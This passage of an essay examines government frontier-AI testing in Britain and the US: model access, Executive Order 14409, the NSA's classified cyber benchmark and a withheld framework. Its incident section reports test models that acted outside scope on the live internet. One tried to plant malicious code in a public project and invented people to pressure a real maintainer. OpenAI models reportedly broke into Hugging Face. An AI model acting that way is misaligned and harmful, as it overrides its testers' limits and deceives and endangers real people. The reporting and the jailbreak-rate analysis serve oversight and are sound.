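Secrecy about which models the institute tests is harder to defend. In 2024 a committee of MPs, worried that developers were not providing unreleased models, asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested and what the developers had changed as a result, Computer Weekly reported. Asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given early access to their latest models, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. A terrorist would learn nothing useful from a yes or no answer. By July Narayan had told Parliament that the institute received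 recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested almost two months earlier, in July. UK AISI gave public evidence in October, on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

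### Access by invitation

UK AISI has no legal right to access developers' models, so it relies on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warned in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this access had come under threat. Beaumont noted that the government's memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. Such memorandums normally record intentions and do not create enforceable duties.

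Voluntary cooperation from companies has given the institute considerable access. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, The Star reported. But companies may stop cooperating when a test matters most. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when a company and the public authorities disagree about safety. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British law. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had proposed a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

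The government has so far been willing to consider narrower measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published in October, said the government would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, including how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to it by legislating alone.

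Reynolds has a point, since a developer could release its models in Britain late or not at all. Parliament could also order a company to hand over a model, but it would find it much harder to compel the weekly help from engineers, over four months, that made the 2025 work useful. The case for a law is that UK AISI currently has no remedy against a developer that refuses to cooperate at all.

British law would not help if the US government refused access. The US order of June 2026 barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, and on its face the ban would include British civil servants. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July a Commons committee cited restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies".

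### The cyber test that reached real people

Deep access also carries risks for people outside the test. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that models in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on simulated networks. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models access to the open internet to test their full capabilities.

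In 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions outside the test. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a real maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

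Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere because the runs were not independent. One model left public messages and accounts behind, and later ones found and used them.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had set some tasks up wrongly, which made them appear to the model to be unsolvable within the intended scope. It had also not told the models what they were forbidden to do online, an omission that the law firm Pinsent Masons also noted. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the institute's general security monitoring detected the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when unusual traffic left the institute's systems. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Developers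 had similar accidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, as eWeek reported.

The incident raises the question of a tester's legal exposure for what a model does. Anthropic's 2023 list did not cover this, because Anthropic was worried about what a model might write. The only legal point in UK AISI's account is that GitHub, the website hosting the software project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the model had left behind and contacted the other people affected.

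UK AISI has since stopped granting internet access by default in these tests, and staff must now justify it each time. The institute is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen. It checks that the intended solution to a task works, and it planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The tighter controls could make the tests less realistic, because real hackers can use the whole internet. UK AISI says it is trying to keep the tests as realistic as it safely can.

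## The US testing centre and the classified benchmark

The US government borrowed most of its specialists from agencies that already employed them. Under President Biden, it set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

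The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put UK AISI's budget at around $80 million a year, so its £360 million should last about six years. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads (an illustrative figure), $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. A centre of that size can't employ its own virologists, chemists, bomb designers and hackers.

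### Specialists on loan

In November 2024, US AISI launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency, or NSA, which handles signals intelligence), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members contribute specialists and technical infrastructure, and together they develop tests and run red-teaming exercises in fields from nuclear security to conventional weapons.

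This is a sensible way to get expertise cheaply, because the members already employ weapons experts with security clearances and have secure rooms for them to work in. But a physicist on loan from a weapons laboratory still works for the laboratory, so the centre gets her time only when the laboratory can spare her.

The centre also needed models for these people to test. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which led to joint work on safeguards that both companies described in September 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover testing before and after release and allow tests in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and specialists from across government can take part. CAISI had completed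 more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

A cleared specialist could therefore question a model without safeguards in a room where she could speak freely. She might still be unable to tell the developer what she found, because the announcement promises "information-sharing" only in general terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

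### Executive Order 14409

A month after the new agreements, the White House gave the most sensitive part of the work to other agencies. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

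The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", which roughly means how well a model can hack. The agencies use it to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The order contains no numbers or technical criteria.

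A developer can then take part in three ways. It can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials may therefore see a model well before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Thirty days is enough to run a prepared benchmark but short for finding a weakness, letting the developer fix it and testing again. UK AISI and OpenAI spent about four months doing that in 2025.

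The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This does little to address Anthropic's 2023 complaint, since a company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which skill was responsible. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the senator took the order to mean that the NSA director decides when to share. The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous because it comes straight after the clause about sharing, but it more naturally refers to the threshold, and developers have no right to the result on either reading.

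Section 3 does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear testing. A model could give excellent advice on nerve agents and still fall below the threshold if it were poor at hacking. The NNSA's nuclear tests and the centre's own work on biology and chemistry could continue, but the order neither requires nor funds them.

The order also provides no legal immunity, no safe harbor for a company whose model produces controlled information during a test, and no rights enforceable against the government. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and makes no exception for good-faith testers. Such testers would still be unlikely targets, but a private company's lawyers would probably want written assurance after UK AISI's accident in July, when models in a hacking test acted against real people.

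Participation is voluntary, and section 3 rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if large developers declined, the criteria were narrow or the review was too short. However, Anthropic's competitors may not feel entirely free to refuse, because in the same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from foreign nationals.

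### The reports stop, with one exception

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo added that the centre would probably keep evaluating models internally.

Yet on 17 July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI also described its method, which places models on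 a scale where 400 extra points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half the tasks would solve about 91% of them after gaining 400 points.

NIST did not explain why it could publish this after the reported order. Most likely, the pause applied only to American models. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2 publicly, so there was no unreleased product to protect, and the government likes to show where Chinese models fall short. Budd had made a similar point three weeks earlier. In his letter, he praised the NSA's expertise but also credited CAISI with publicly exposing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. The letter may have helped, or officials may have approved a single exception, but the reports did not resume in general. Members of Congress began asking in August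 why they had stopped, and in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

American buyers therefore got a government assessment of a Chinese model but not of the newest American ones. Developers publish their own safety reports, but the centre was useful because it wasn't selling the models.

### A framework that companies could read but not keep

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but declined to release it. The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted, and outside observers had expected to see it. On 4 August, officials presented it at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

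Even the companies, which had sent back edits on a draft, did not get a copy of the final text. Officials at the meeting would not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so they were working largely from memory. The sources still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or exactly which models were covered. One said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one, which is too vague for a company planning a release. The final text also had no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly.

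The framework was to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This matters for security because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and as NIST pointed out about GLM-5.2, people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. These are good reasons to test a powerful open model before release, when the results can still affect the decision to release it. The exemption does spare smaller developers some trouble, and a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over Chinese companies even without the exemption.

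Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It objects that the executive branch is choosing, without legislation, which companies can release products and which customers get them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The order gives the government no formal power to block a release, so the complaint about companies overstates what the order says. The complaint about customers is more accurate, because the government helps choose the trusted partners. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

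The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld everything it had found, which came to 30 records and 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

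- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the scheme;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. Forlini (2026) reported that officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

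The government's main ground for withholding the framework is national security, an exemption that covers only properly classified information. But in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that the administration need not broadcast things just because they are unclassified, which suggests the framework was unclassified at the time. The official may have been speaking loosely, or somebody may have classified the document later, which the rules allow under certain conditions. The government also relied on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and on the confidentiality of its internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

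### The centre in November 2026

CAISSI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and says the centre coordinates with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. The May agreements also allow classified testing. The centre's staff may well take part in that testing, but the remit does not put them in charge of it.

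The centre also lacks a permanent director. The government fired a new director within days of his appointment in April 2026. His replacement, presumably the Chris Fall who announced the May agreements, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for the move. By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited by ABC News.

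Supporters of the change think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it needs. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. The critics have the better evidence so far, because Cairncross reportedly helped stop the centre's reports and his office withheld the framework. The centre can still report accurately to the government on a model if it reports to him, but the public would have trouble finding out if it did not do so.

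### Two routes to a shared standard

For hacking, the NSA's benchmark could be the common baseline that Anthropic wanted in 2023. The NSA knows from its own operations which skills matter, much as the NNSA's staff know which details of a nuclear weapon matter. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions secret. The best test of hacking ability uses real techniques, possibly including unpatched software flaws, and publishing those would help the attackers the test is meant to guard against. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data.

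The case for hiding the results is weaker. A public ranking might help criminals choose a model, but UK AISI has published evaluations of the hacking abilities of named models, and developers describe those abilities in their own system cards. There is some reason to keep the threshold secret, because a developer who knew it exactly could tune a model to score just below it. There seems to be no good reason to hide how a company submits a model.

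A more basic problem is that the NSA helps write the benchmark and its director decides which models exceed the threshold. If the threshold is wrong, nobody outside the government can notice. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that hacks well, and a senior NSA official said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but those limits are in the framework, which the public may not read. The government could divide these jobs and still keep the questions secret, for example by having cleared researchers at a national laboratory run the benchmark independently.

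Testing for chemical risks has been more open. In October 2026 Scale AI introduced DualChem, a benchmark that grew out of its February 2025 agreement with US AISI. Government specialists helped decide its scope and question categories. DualChem tests whether a model will help with chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and whether it recognises the danger, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). This is harder than refusing anything that sounds alarming, which would make a model safe but useless to legitimate researchers such as pesticide chemists. The arrangement also made government expertise public while the centre's own reports were on hold, because Scale could publish the work itself. A similar arrangement would help much less with nuclear weapons, because the specialists could not put what they know into a public test.

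An open standard need not publish its questions. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private and publishes the scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt to break a model's safeguards on chemical weapons succeeds. It is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both sound low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent and succeeded with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success would be:

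n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

That gives about 49 attempts for Astra and 12 for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and companies ban accounts. These numbers are therefore only a rough guide, but anyone can check the calculation and dispute it.

Published results also let outsiders find out when a test has stopped being useful. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that recent gains in biology were concentrated in difficult tasks, which are thought most relevant to real risks. An average score could easily hide this pattern. Only people with access to the NSA's results can run the same check on its benchmark. The NSA could follow Gray Swan's example with little risk to security by naming the models it has tested and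 stating which of them crossed the threshold.
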